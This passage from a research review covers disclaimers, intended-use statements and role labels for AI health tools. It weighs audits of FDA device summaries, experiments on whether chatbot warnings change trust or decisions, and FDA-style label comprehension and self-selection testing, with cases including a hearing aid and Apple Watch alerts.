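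Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, carried out the broadest recent audit. They screened 1,105 summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. They set aside 586 that contained no relevant evidence and analysed the other 519. Three of the principles bear on intended use:

| Evidence in the summary | Share of the 519 analysed | Share of all 1,105 |
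|---|---|---|
| Results for subgroups, or other work on fairness | 25.0% | 12% |
| Testing at several sites or on outside data | 33.5% | 16% |
| Usability, such as how clinicians work with the device | 26.2% | 12% |

The right-hand column, calculated from the paper's counts, better shows what someone would find in a summary picked at random. By that measure, about seven in eight summaries do not indicate whether the device works equally well for different groups, such as women and men.

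Basic facts about the people in the tests are often missing too. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 devices, which found that 81.6% of summaries left out participants' ages and only 3.6% gave their race or ethnicity. Reporting may be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found race or ethnicity in 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the 2024 summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, which doctors need to work out how many alarms are false.

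Even the intended population can be unclear. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that summaries report age ranges so unevenly that researchers may misjudge which devices are for children. A hospital choosing a device for a children's ward could face the same problem.

The gaps also appear in Japan, where *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 approved products. None had complete published information on the age, sex and ethnicity of the patients in its performance tests, and 16 had only the number of cases. One product had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 37.1% in a test on 217 cases, 112 of them with COVID-19. It therefore wrongly flagged about 66 of the 105 people without the infection. A doctor cannot tell from the published data whether those 66 were mostly old, young, male or female.

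A maker may have run a test even if the summary doesn't mention it. The FDA sees a fuller file, and the device's instructions may contain more. But a patient, or a hospital that has not yet bought the device, may have little other information. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) suggests that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders few ways to judge whether a device is fair.

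Among the summaries that Salih and colleagues analysed, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share with evidence on usability, which includes tests with the people who will operate the device, fell from 36.2% to 16.2% over the same period.

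## Experiments on disclaimers and role labels

Audits can show how often disclaimers appear, and Flathers and colleagues found them in 11% of answers, but audits cannot show how disclaimers affect readers. To measure that, researchers need to give a disclaimer to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. Several teams have tried this with health advice. Most asked people what they would do with the advice, and only a few recorded a choice.

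### A spoken disclaimer on harmful advice

The best evidence in favour of disclaimers predates ChatGPT. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) reports an experiment with 32 adults in March and April 2020. Each person read four questions about medicines aloud to four simulated voice assistants, which a research assistant operated.

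Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant had given the same answers in an earlier study, and clinicians had judged them potentially harmful. In one task, a person with asthma who takes a blood thinner asks what to take for a headache. The assistant lists aspirin, Advil and similar painkillers, which can cause serious bleeding in someone on a blood thinner.

The researchers varied whether the assistant repeated the question correctly or in garbled form before answering, and whether it added after the answer that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". Every participant heard all four combinations and then said what they would do.

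The disclaimer had a large effect on one answer, whether people would contact a doctor or another health professional. They said they would in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (6%).

However, in 54 of the 128 trials (42%) people said they would follow the harmful advice. The paper reports an effect on that choice only for the repeated question. People said they would follow the advice in 33 of 64 trials after a correct repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. This evidence is weak, because the reported test statistic gives a P value of about 0.08 unless the test was one-sided. Some of the extra calls to a doctor may have come from people who would otherwise have searched for more information, not from people about to take the aspirin.

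If the effect of the repetition is real, it is a problem for newer systems. Modern chatbots usually show that they have understood the question, and that seems to make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

In interviews, one participant took the disclaimer as a sign of "a real company", while another dismissed it as "Cover Yourself". Some said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time, which is consistent with research on habituation.

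The study had only 32 participants, 30 of whom had adequate health literacy. They read out scripted questions about illnesses the researchers had assigned to them. The disclaimer mentioned a doctor moments before the researchers asked participants what they would do, so some may simply have repeated the suggestion. People who said they would contact a professional were also less sure they would do it (6.2 on a 7-point scale) than people who planned to look for more information (6.8).

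### Fifteen chatbot answers

For *But it sounded confident*, Kerstin Denecke and Elia Gabarron ran a larger survey of 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. In August 2025, each participant read the same 15 invented exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven of the chatbot's answers had a disclaimer and eight did not. After each exchange, participants rated whether the advice was accurate, whether they would follow it and whether they would seek a second opinion.

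The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 89% for answers without one. The 41% is doubtful because, according to the paper, at most 16% of people disagreed and at most 21% were neutral for any answer without a disclaimer. Those figures add up to at most 78%, which leaves more than a fifth of the responses to that answer unaccounted for.

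The overlap between these ranges does not show that disclaimers have no effect, because the survey used only one version of each answer. Isolating the effect would require two versions of each answer that differ only in the disclaimer. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer gave correct advice, while four of the eight without one gave wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered trust by about two points on a 7-point scale, and people who distrust an answer have a reason to seek a second opinion even without a disclaimer. The wrong advice could therefore have made people more likely to seek a second opinion on the answers without disclaimers, hiding a real effect.

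The chatbot wrongly told a user to ignore heartburn because "Heartburn is never dangerous", then added that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion. Of the 115 people, 89% said they would seek a second opinion. The disclaimer may not be the reason, since 77% had also judged the advice inaccurate, and when a wrong answer about a rash had no disclaimer, about 88% still wanted a second opinion.

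The order of the answers and the wording of the disclaimers also make the results harder to interpret. Everyone saw the answers in the same order, so by the later ones people may have become tired or better at spotting bad advice. An AI tool wrote the disclaimers, and some stated "I am an AI and cannot diagnose", while others gave referral advice, such as to consult a healthcare provider. One answer about chest pain told the user to call emergency services and added that this did not replace medical care. People who agreed to seek a second opinion after reading that answer may just have meant that they would go to hospital as instructed.

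People had the most trouble with a wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision. The chatbot attributed the symptoms to "eye strain or dehydration", and 36% thought this was accurate. A disclaimer would be most useful on a plausible error like this, but this answer had none, so it is not known whether one would have helped.

### Ratings of trust and influence

Todkar used a better design but a weaker measure. The survey combined three topics with four disclaimer conditions: small type at the end, bold type at the end, a banner at the top, and no disclaimer. Each of the 52 participants rated about ten short texts. On health texts, the disclaimer read "This is general information, not medical advice."

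| Placement | How much people said the disclaimer influenced them (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small, at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold, at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

The differences between placements were not statistically significant. The other scores are also hard to trust, because people who had no disclaimer to influence them still had a score of 3.12.

The survey could also have tested whether disclaimers raise trust by comparing trust in the same texts with and without one, but the paper does not report trust by disclaimer placement. Todkar's only evidence for that effect comes from open comments. The participants were unusually well educated, and many had a master's degree.

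A much larger experiment found that a disclaimer had no effect on trust. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 German adults a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They recruited the participants in October 2023, when many people were still new to such chatbots. Some participants, chosen at random, first read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems.

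The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the smallest difference the researchers had decided in advance would count as meaningful. People's existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more. In a check on whether participants had taken in the notice, 55% failed. Leaving them out did not change the result, so missing the notice does not fully explain it.

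All the chatbot's information about sunscreen was correct, so lower trust would not have made anyone safer. A notice should make people doubt wrong answers but still use correct ones, and an average trust rating cannot show whether it does both.

### Trials that recorded choices

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers showed feedback under ChatGPT's name that argued for the other, and recorded whether the student switched. In half the trial, they prominently displayed the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." with the feedback.

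Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a warning that halves the odds of switching or one that more than doubles them. The students gave the AI's advice about half the weight people usually give advice in such experiments, which left little room for a warning to reduce it further. Patients may defer to a chatbot more than medical students do.

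The researchers had designed the cases so that both diagnoses fitted. Switching was therefore not a mistake, so the trial cannot show whether the warning prevents over-reliance. The warning may have made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% explained why they disagreed with the AI when they had seen the warning, compared with 51% when they had not, although this difference could be due to chance.

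*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) did use advice that was clearly right or wrong, though not about health. In four experiments, 131 people sorted images, either abstract shapes or pictures that might be real or AI-generated. They first worked alone, then did a second session with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, got steadily worse until it was right only 45% of the time, and then recovered. The best performers earned a bonus, which gave people a reason to care about their answers.

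The researchers told all participants that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They also told some participants to stay cautious, use their intuition and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

| | Told that errors may occur | Also told to stay cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Accepted correct advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |

The extra instruction did not improve performance overall. A more sensitive analysis that adjusted for how well each person had done alone found that cautious participants gained slightly less from correct advice and were not clearly better protected from wrong advice. Only one of the four experiments suggested a benefit. The comparison group also knew about the errors, so the study compared a stronger warning with a weaker one. Participants heard the stronger warning only once, at the start.

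A small loss of trust in correct advice can matter more than it appears to. Suppose a health chatbot is right in 90 of 100 answers, and a warning makes people reject an extra 5% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Out of every 100 answers, people then reject 4.5 more right ones and 0.5 more wrong ones. The warning does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as following a right one does good. That may be true of insulin doses but probably isn't of sleep advice.

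### Explaining why AI makes mistakes

A short warning may fail because it does not explain what goes wrong. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared the same ChatGPT warning with a fuller explanation. American adults read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. They then rated how far they agreed with statements related to the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

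In the first experiment, with 603 people, one group saw the short warning after the article. Another group first read a 174-word explanation of how AI systems pick up human biases and invent facts. The short warning changed neither trust in AI nor agreement with the misleading claims. The explanation lowered trust, but people who had read it agreed with the claims about as much as people who had not.

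The second experiment, with 620 people, added a correction after the article. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it described the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced agreement with the claims. The article had no detectable influence on people who read both the explanation and the correction. The correction alone was not significantly better than the explanation alone, so it is unclear which is more effective.

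People can therefore distrust AI in general and still believe a particular answer. The researchers suggest that readers did not know enough economics to find the flaws, and many patients would not know enough medicine to find them in a medical answer. But economic opinions also depend on politics, and nobody in the experiment had to act on the article.

A chatbot's maker can describe the kinds of error the system tends to make, even though it does not know which individual answers are wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people deal with wrong AI answers. They found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one experiment they helped people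 catch errors in three kinds of task.

This is a reason to keep the line "It can miss signs that you are getting worse" in the low-mood chatbot's statement, and a better argument for detail than any result on disclaimers. But none of the studies in the review compared a risky subject such as medicine with a safer one, so nobody has shown that people check health answers more carefully than other answers.

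Sources can also help people check an answer, but the results conflict. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI answers. According to the review, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

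Citations had a much less helpful association among doctors, who followed cited advice more often even when it was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered clinical questions with 70.8% accuracy on their own and 82.6% with a language model. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician took the correct advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways, but doctors may also have treated a reference as proof without opening it.

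Training does not remove the danger either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers offered them all ChatGPT's suggestions on six fictional cases, but planted serious errors in the suggestions for one group. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the planted errors did worse. The comparison group received error-free suggestions, so part of the gap may reflect good advice that the other group missed. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Still, a one-line disclaimer under a chat window seems unlikely to prevent mistakes that physicians made even after 20 hours of training.

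### A nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT

A product's name can also tell people what part it plays in their care. In July 2025 Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to read advice from one of three sources:

- "Nurse Dobson", a licensed nurse who answered through a patient website
- an "AI nurse", a system custom-trained on medical data to simulate a health professional
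- ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use

Participants read three conversations: one about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, one about going to hospital with chest discomfort, and one about freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The first two columns of ratings below come from the cholesterol and chest conversations. Participants gave the ratings in the third column after reading all three.

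| Source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the patient follow it? (1 to 4) | Competence of the source (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

People rated the human nurse higher on every measure, and their ratings of the "AI nurse" and ChatGPT did not differ significantly. Greussing and colleagues found a similar preference for humans in a second experiment, in which 1,059 Germans read the sunscreen information from either a scientist or a chatbot. Trust averaged 5.64 out of 7 for the scientist and 5.11 for the chatbot.

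People rated the advice from the two AI sources about the same, which is discouraging for intended-use statements. One description presented the system as made for health, and the other said it was not built for clinical use, a limit that belongs in such a statement. Landrum and colleagues offer some possible reasons: each person saw only one source and could not compare, ChatGPT was already familiar, and its description did not mention errors. A statement such as "It often misses heart attacks in women" might have affected people's ratings more than a general remark about purpose.

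The human nurse's advantage is relevant to laws such as California's AB 489, which bans falsely implying a licence. If a chatbot passed as a human nurse, its advice might gain a modest 0.3 or 0.4 points or so in credibility on this scale, whether the advice was right or wrong. The experiment could not measure the harm from people believing wrong advice, because the cholesterol and chest advice was accurate in every version.

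The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as the source did. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46 for credibility, while accurate advice that did not scored 3.12. The gap was wider for chest discomfort, where the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. People were right to be wary of reassurance about chest pain, but distrusting surprising advice would not protect them from a wrong answer that sounded sensible.

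The researchers also measured medical scepticism with questions such as whether people thought they understood their health better than most doctors. More sceptical people rated the "AI nurse" as more competent, but not ChatGPT. The correlation was weak (0.18) and came from an exploratory analysis. If it holds, a medical job title would appeal most to people who are least inclined to check the advice with a doctor.

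The experiment's main weakness is that it excluded participants who could not identify the source of the advice. That is sensible for studying how people react to a label they have noticed, but users of a real app who miss the label still receive the advice. Participants also judged what a fictional patient should do, and they might be more careful or more desperate about their own symptoms.

### Where the results agree and why they clash

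| Study | Caution shown | Quality of the advice | What the researchers measured | Effect of the caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bickmore and colleagues | Not an alternative to a doctor's advice | Harmful | Stated plans | More people would contact a professional |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Several wordings | Ten answers right, five wrong | Stated plans | Impossible to isolate |
| Todkar | "Not medical advice" and similar lines | General information | Self-rated influence | None detected for placement |
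| Greussing and colleagues | Unknown data sources | Correct | Ratings of trust | None detected |
| Kıyak and colleagues | ChatGPT can make mistakes | Ambiguous | Changes of diagnosis | None detected |
| Spearing and colleagues | The same line, or a full explanation | Misleading | Agreement with claims | None detected, though the explanation lowered general trust |
| Peters and Scharlau | Stay cautious and decide for yourself | Right or wrong | Choices | Slightly less benefit from correct advice |

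In the experiments, general reminders that AI can make mistakes had little effect. The spoken disclaimer tested by Bickmore and colleagues was an exception, perhaps because of its wording. It mentioned a doctor, which suggested something people could do, and the researchers counted how many people planned to do it. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't tell people whom to contact. Advice to "check important info" does suggest an action, but a patient may not know which information is important or where to check it.

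The experiments also measured different outcomes, so the results on trust and the results on plans contradict each other less than they first appear to. A disclaimer can remind someone to call a doctor without changing how much they trust the chatbot. People can also lose trust in AI but still believe what it told them, as happened with the economics article.

The year of a study may matter too. Medical disclaimers from voice assistants were fairly new to people in 2020, but a medical student in a recent trial had probably seen ChatGPT's warning hundreds of times.

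Some of the studies that found no effect are more convincing than others. Greussing and colleagues recruited enough people to have a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had specified, so a substantial effect on trust in their setting is unlikely. The trial with medical students was too small to rule out an important change in either direction. None of the experiments tested a statement about who should not use the product, so the lack of effect from "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is weak evidence that a statement such as "Do not use this if you have ever had a manic episode" would not work.

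### What a decisive trial would measure

More studies of stated plans would not settle the question, because someone can sincerely intend to ask a doctor and still ask a chatbot. Even the randomised trial by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, used intention as its main outcome. It tested a short animation and a set of images, and asked people whether they would put lower-risk and higher-risk health questions to ChatGPT. The analysis included 592 Australian adults without a university education.

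A better trial would follow people who had chosen to use a product such as the low-mood chatbot. The researchers would randomly give them one of three versions: no statement about the chatbot's purpose, the line "Not medical advice", or the full intended-use statement. All three versions would include the crisis number, because withholding it would be unethical. Beforehand, the researchers would use a questionnaire to identify users for whom the chatbot was unsuitable, and would tell them the result only if they were in danger.

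The main outcome would be whether unsuitable users stopped or contacted a professional, and whether suitable users carried on. App records could show who stopped, and clinic records, with permission, could show who attended an appointment. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, checking and reliance separately, because a person may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. If the statement failed, a short test of what users remembered would show whether they had not noticed it or had noticed it but not acted on it.

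The researchers should also record responses to right and wrong advice separately, as the study of 46 physicians did. Those physicians took correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 65% of the cases where they had been right. A statement that raised only the rate of resisting wrong advice would clearly succeed. If it also lowered the rate of taking correct advice by the same amount, its value would depend on how often the chatbot was wrong and how much harm its errors did.

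Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 15% of unsuitable users stop without a statement and 20% stop with a good one. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 900 unsuitable users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in five is unsuitable, they would need about 4,500 users per group, or 13,500 for three groups. No experiment described here had nearly that many, but a company with a popular chatbot could enrol them quickly. It could also follow them for several weeks to see whether the statement still had any effect once they had become used to it.

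## Tests of whether people can tell who a product is for

Few makers could run a trial with 13,500 users, but a much smaller test can show whether people can tell from an intended-use statement that a product is unsuitable for them. Makers of non-prescription medicines in the United States already run such tests, because shoppers choose these medicines without a doctor's help.

Researchers use two methods to test whether people can tell who a product is for. In a label comprehension study, they check whether readers understand the label and can apply it to an imaginary person. In a self-selection study, people decide whether the product suits their own age and health. These studies can show that a label fails, but not that people will follow a label they understand.

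### Label comprehension studies

US law requires a medicine's label to be written so that an ordinary person is likely to read and understand it under the usual conditions of purchase and use. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises makers to start by listing the messages with the greatest consequences for health, such as who should not take the medicine and when to stop. For each message, the maker sets a target for the share of people who must understand it, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do.

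Participants then answer questions about invented people. In one of the FDA's examples, Sally is pregnant and wants to take Drug X, and participants say whether the label allows it. Participants could guess right half the time, so the interviewer also asks for a reason.

The FDA advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, since people who don't know the answer may pick it because it sounds right. The same bias could have raised the scores in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, which asked people whether they would seek a second opinion.

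The sample should include people with low literacy, in about the same proportion as among American adults. Researchers measure literacy with a validated reading test because years of schooling are an unreliable guide. An interviewer can read the questions aloud so that participants who understood the label don't fail because a question was hard to read. The FDA wants makers to aim for a fourth- or fifth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 9- to 11-year-old, which is well below the eighth-grade maximum in its advice on patient labelling for devices.

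### Self-selection studies

A person can know that pregnant women should avoid a medicine and still misjudge whether their own illness rules it out. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) therefore recommends asking people about themselves. After reading the label, each participant answers "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" and explains why. The researchers ask about medical history only afterwards, because asking about diabetes first, for example, would hint that it matters. They may also need to examine participants or run laboratory tests to check whether the decisions were right.

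Recruitment advertisements should not describe the product, and researchers may have to seek out people with the conditions that the label excludes. The sample must again include people with low literacy.

The FDA suggests sorting the answers into four groups. The figures below are invented and show how 100 people might respond to the statement for the low-mood chatbot.

| Decision | 80 suitable people | 20 unsuitable people |
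|---|---|---|
| "I could use it" | 76 (correct) | 10 (wrong) |
| "I should not use it" | 4 (wrong) | 10 (correct) |

Overall, 86% of people decide correctly. Of the 86 who would use the chatbot, 76 (88%) are suitable. Only half of the unsuitable people decline it. The FDA accepts any of these three rates as the main result, provided the maker chooses one before the study starts. For a product that could harm unsuitable users, the most informative rate is the share of unsuitable people who decline it. The other two rates can be high even when this one is low, if most participants are suitable.

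The FDA sets no universal pass mark. The maker must justify a target on medical grounds, and the lower end of the result's 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, must be above that target. If 21 unsuitable people read the chatbot's statement and 18 correctly decline, the rate is 86%, but the interval, calculated by a standard method, is about 65% to 95%, so the statement would fail an 80% target. At the same 86% rate, the maker would need to test about 190 unsuitable people to pass.

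Some wrong answers can count as right if the maker defines the exceptions in advance. A 54-year-old might choose a medicine for people aged 55 and over, explaining that their birthday is next month. The FDA would accept that as a reasonable exception because the person understood the age limit.

### Devices sold directly to consumers

The FDA's expectations for medical devices are similar but less detailed. According to its *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Medical Devices*, a device sold without a prescription typically has labelling that lets people diagnose their own condition, decide whether the device is appropriate, and treat and manage the condition themselves. Its makers test it with lay people in realistic conditions, which can include dim light and distractions. The agency also mentions over-reliance on a device's output as a possible risk of new devices.

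These expectations would be hard to meet for the therapy chatbot that the FDA's advisory committee discussed. If the maker sold it without a prescription, users would have to recognise major depression and judge its severity without a clinician.

The FDA has no formal guidance on self-selection studies for devices, according to *5 Tips for Conducting Self-Selection Studies for Over-the-Counter Medical Devices* (Aronchick, 2026), so makers have to rely on talks by officials and on comments about their own applications. Aronchick, who works for a consultancy that runs such studies, writes that the agency expects a study even if the maker thinks a wrong choice would do little harm. Requests for the FDA's device centre to review usability work on non-prescription devices rose from 10 in 2018 to 102 in 2023.

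Officials have also indicated informally that participants should decide from the outer packaging alone, without the instructions inside the box. For an app, the equivalent would be the app store listing and any screens shown before first use. Aronchick recommends letting participants go through the app's real sign-up screens on a phone.

Emergo by UL's *Self-Selection Studies* (2020), an earlier article from the same consultancy, recommends testing people just outside the limits, such as a 17-year-old for a product restricted to adults. It reports that most failures occur because the exclusion is hard to see or confusingly worded. Some people understand that a product is not for them and use it anyway, and clearer wording will not stop them.

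### A hearing aid that looked like earbuds

A study of a non-prescription hearing aid shows how badly packaging can convey who a product is for. Salwei (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Usability of an Over-the-Counter Medical Device*, tested the Jabra Enhance Plus, a $799 device that looks like a pair of wireless earbuds and is intended for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. The tests ran from December 2020 to August 2021, before the product went on sale. Participants read the box and decided whether the device was appropriate for them. Later they answered ten questions about the device and who should not use it.

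| Round | Participants | Judged the box correctly | Average score on the ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 intended users | 3 (60%) | 50% |
| 2 | 15 intended users | 12 (80%) | 75% |
| 3 | 21 unintended users | 10 (48%) | 60% |

Most of the unintended users had normal hearing, so a wrong choice carried little risk for them. Those at greater risk did worse. All three participants with severe hearing loss and three of four with tinnitus (ringing in the ears) wrongly said the device would suit them. The paper lists five participants with tinnitus and does not explain the difference. The main danger is that such buyers put off seeing a doctor about a serious condition.

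Over half of the unintended users did not realise from the box that the product was a hearing aid. The text about its purpose was small and hard to read, so people often did not notice it. The success rate stayed at 10 out of 21 after they opened the box. Most of the warnings were in a manual at the bottom of the box, partly hidden by a cardboard insert.

Even so, the unintended users rated reading the box as very easy, at 4.7 out of 5 on average. A maker that only asked people whether the label was clear would have missed the problem.

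Understanding also varied from one exclusion to another. All 21 correctly answered the question about ear infections, but only five correctly answered the one about severe hearing loss. Most people know whether they have an ear infection, but they have to compare their hearing with other people's to judge whether their hearing loss is severe.

The researchers recommended larger type for the exclusions on the box and an app screen where users would confirm that they understood them. The maker did neither before release, but it made the product's purpose clearer on the box. Salwei reports concern that prominent warnings would deter customers, and that an extra screen would have made setup harder. GN Group, Jabra's parent company, paid for part of the research.

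The 48% rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 68%. It may also be too low, because people invited to a study of a device may assume the device is meant for them. Neutral recruitment of the kind the FDA recommends for medicines would reduce that problem but might not remove it.

The hearing aid was not an AI care system, so its test results cannot predict how many people would decline a chatbot that is unsuitable for them. Chatbots also don't come in a labelled box, and their makers can ask about age and symptoms before the first conversation. The comparison is most useful when a statement about who a product is for depends on severity. People must judge how severe their own symptoms are to interpret "mild low mood", just as they must for "mild to moderate hearing loss", and someone with severe depression may find this just as difficult.

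### Smartwatch alerts outside the intended group

In 2018 the FDA authorised an Apple Watch feature that checks the wearer's pulse for signs of atrial fibrillation. The feature is not intended for anyone under 22 or anyone already diagnosed with the condition.

The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, describes a usability study in which 37 people set up the app, waited about an hour and then answered questions. Thirty-six said that the absence of an alert would not affect their medical decisions. All 35 who answered another question said they would not cut back on care if they had acute symptoms. These are good results for understanding of the feature's role, though they measure stated intentions rather than behavior. But the researchers grouped participants by their interest in heart rhythms, and the summary does not report whether any participants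 belonged to the groups the feature is not meant for, or could tell that they did.

Records from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, suggest that some excluded people used the watch this way. In *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse*, Wyatt, Poole and colleagues (2020) examined 264 patients whose notes from the feature's first four months mentioned an abnormal pulse detected with an Apple Watch. Of these, 23 (8.7%) were under 22 and 58 (22%) already had atrial fibrillation. To turn the feature on, users had to confirm that they were at least 22 and did not have atrial fibrillation.

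However, only 41 of the 264 records explicitly mentioned an alert. Other patients may have checked their pulse themselves, without turning on the restricted feature. The study also covered only people who went to a doctor, so it cannot show what share of all users were unsuitable.

Wyatt and colleagues cite stronger evidence from the Apple Heart Study, a large trial of the same technology. Among participants who began a study visit after an alert, 18% reported an earlier diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm disorder, which disqualified them. Some may have misunderstood the exclusion, and others may have ignored it because they wanted to monitor a condition they knew they had. A clearer statement would help only those who misunderstood. Wyatt and colleagues want stricter controls on access, which could help with both groups, but a control that relies on users' own answers has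 the same weakness as the existing one.

Use outside the intended group is not always harmful. *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* describes children at a referral centre whose families sought tests mainly because of a watch alert. Some never received a diagnosis, but the paper also examines cases where the watch helped find a rhythm disorder.

A more recent Apple feature uses machine learning to look for signs of high blood pressure. FDA documents (2025) limit it to people aged 22 and over who have no diagnosis of high blood pressure and are not pregnant. In the main trial, the feature alerted only 41% of participants who had high blood pressure. At that rate, about 59 of every 100 users with undiagnosed high blood pressure would get no alert, so it matters whether users take the absence of an alert to mean that they don't have the condition.

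Apple (2025) states that the sign-up screens remind users that not everyone with high blood pressure will get an alert. It also mentions eight usability studies, including work on the wording of the sign-up screens and alerts, but gives no results. The FDA's documents do not show, for example, how many pregnant women recognised that they should not use the feature. Two web searches about Apple's features found no published figures on how often people correctly judge whether a feature is for them. The searches did not cover medical databases, so tests of other AI products may exist.

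### Whether clinicians understand model cards

Clinicians have to make a similar decision about their patients. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label that tells clinicians when and how to use a model's output, and when and how not to. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* describes the label as more practical than a standard model card, in which intended use is only one of nine sections. But the 2020 paper is an opinion article and did not test whether clinicians understood the label. One search of PubMed, a database of medical research, and one of a preprint server found no such test of either format.

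Related research gives reasons to doubt that clinicians would read or understand a model card. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), a participant wondered how many people would read a full card "when they're actually on the job". The participants were analysts without AI expertise, so doctors might respond differently. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* draws on interviews to report that clinicians may ignore or misunderstand information that is hard to reach or badly organised. The interviewees wanted the information inside the software, in terms they already knew, such as false positives. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* notes that model cards are not yet widely used, so few clinicians may have seen one.

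Asking clinicians whether a card is clear would not be enough to show that they understand it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on software that explains its own results, cites a study in which clinicians' understanding often differed from their own assessment of it, much as it did for the hearing aid participants who found the box easy to read.

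A label comprehension study would be simple to adapt. Researchers could give optometrists the model card for the British regulator's hypothetical eye program, which is for adults aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. They could then describe three patients with diabetes, a 35-year-old with type 2, a 50-year-old with type 1 and a 62-year-old with type 2, and ask which of them the program is for. Only the 62-year-old meets both criteria. Some participants should have to find the card themselves during a simulated clinic, because the study would otherwise miss people who never open it.

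### Why an open-ended chatbot is harder to test

To score a self-selection study, researchers need to define the correct decision for each participant before they recruit anyone. For the blood pressure feature, that decision depends only on the person's age, diagnosis and pregnancy status. For a general-purpose assistant, it also depends on what the person wants to ask. A man with bipolar disorder might safely ask how to prepare for an appointment with his psychiatrist, but not whether he can stop taking lithium. If researchers asked him whether it was okay for him to use the assistant, either yes or no could be reasonable.

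Testing every case would quickly become impractical. Ten patient groups and 20 kinds of question would make 200 combinations, and clinicians might disagree about many of them. Chatbot users also decide whether to use the product each time they have a new question, unlike hearing aid buyers, who decide once whether to get one. If an update to the model changed which uses are safe, the maker would have to revise the statement and repeat the test.

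Some of the people who most need the warning are hard to recruit for these tests. Someone in a manic episode, for example, may be unable to give informed consent. Researchers could enrol people who have recovered, but those people may decide differently than they would have during the episode.

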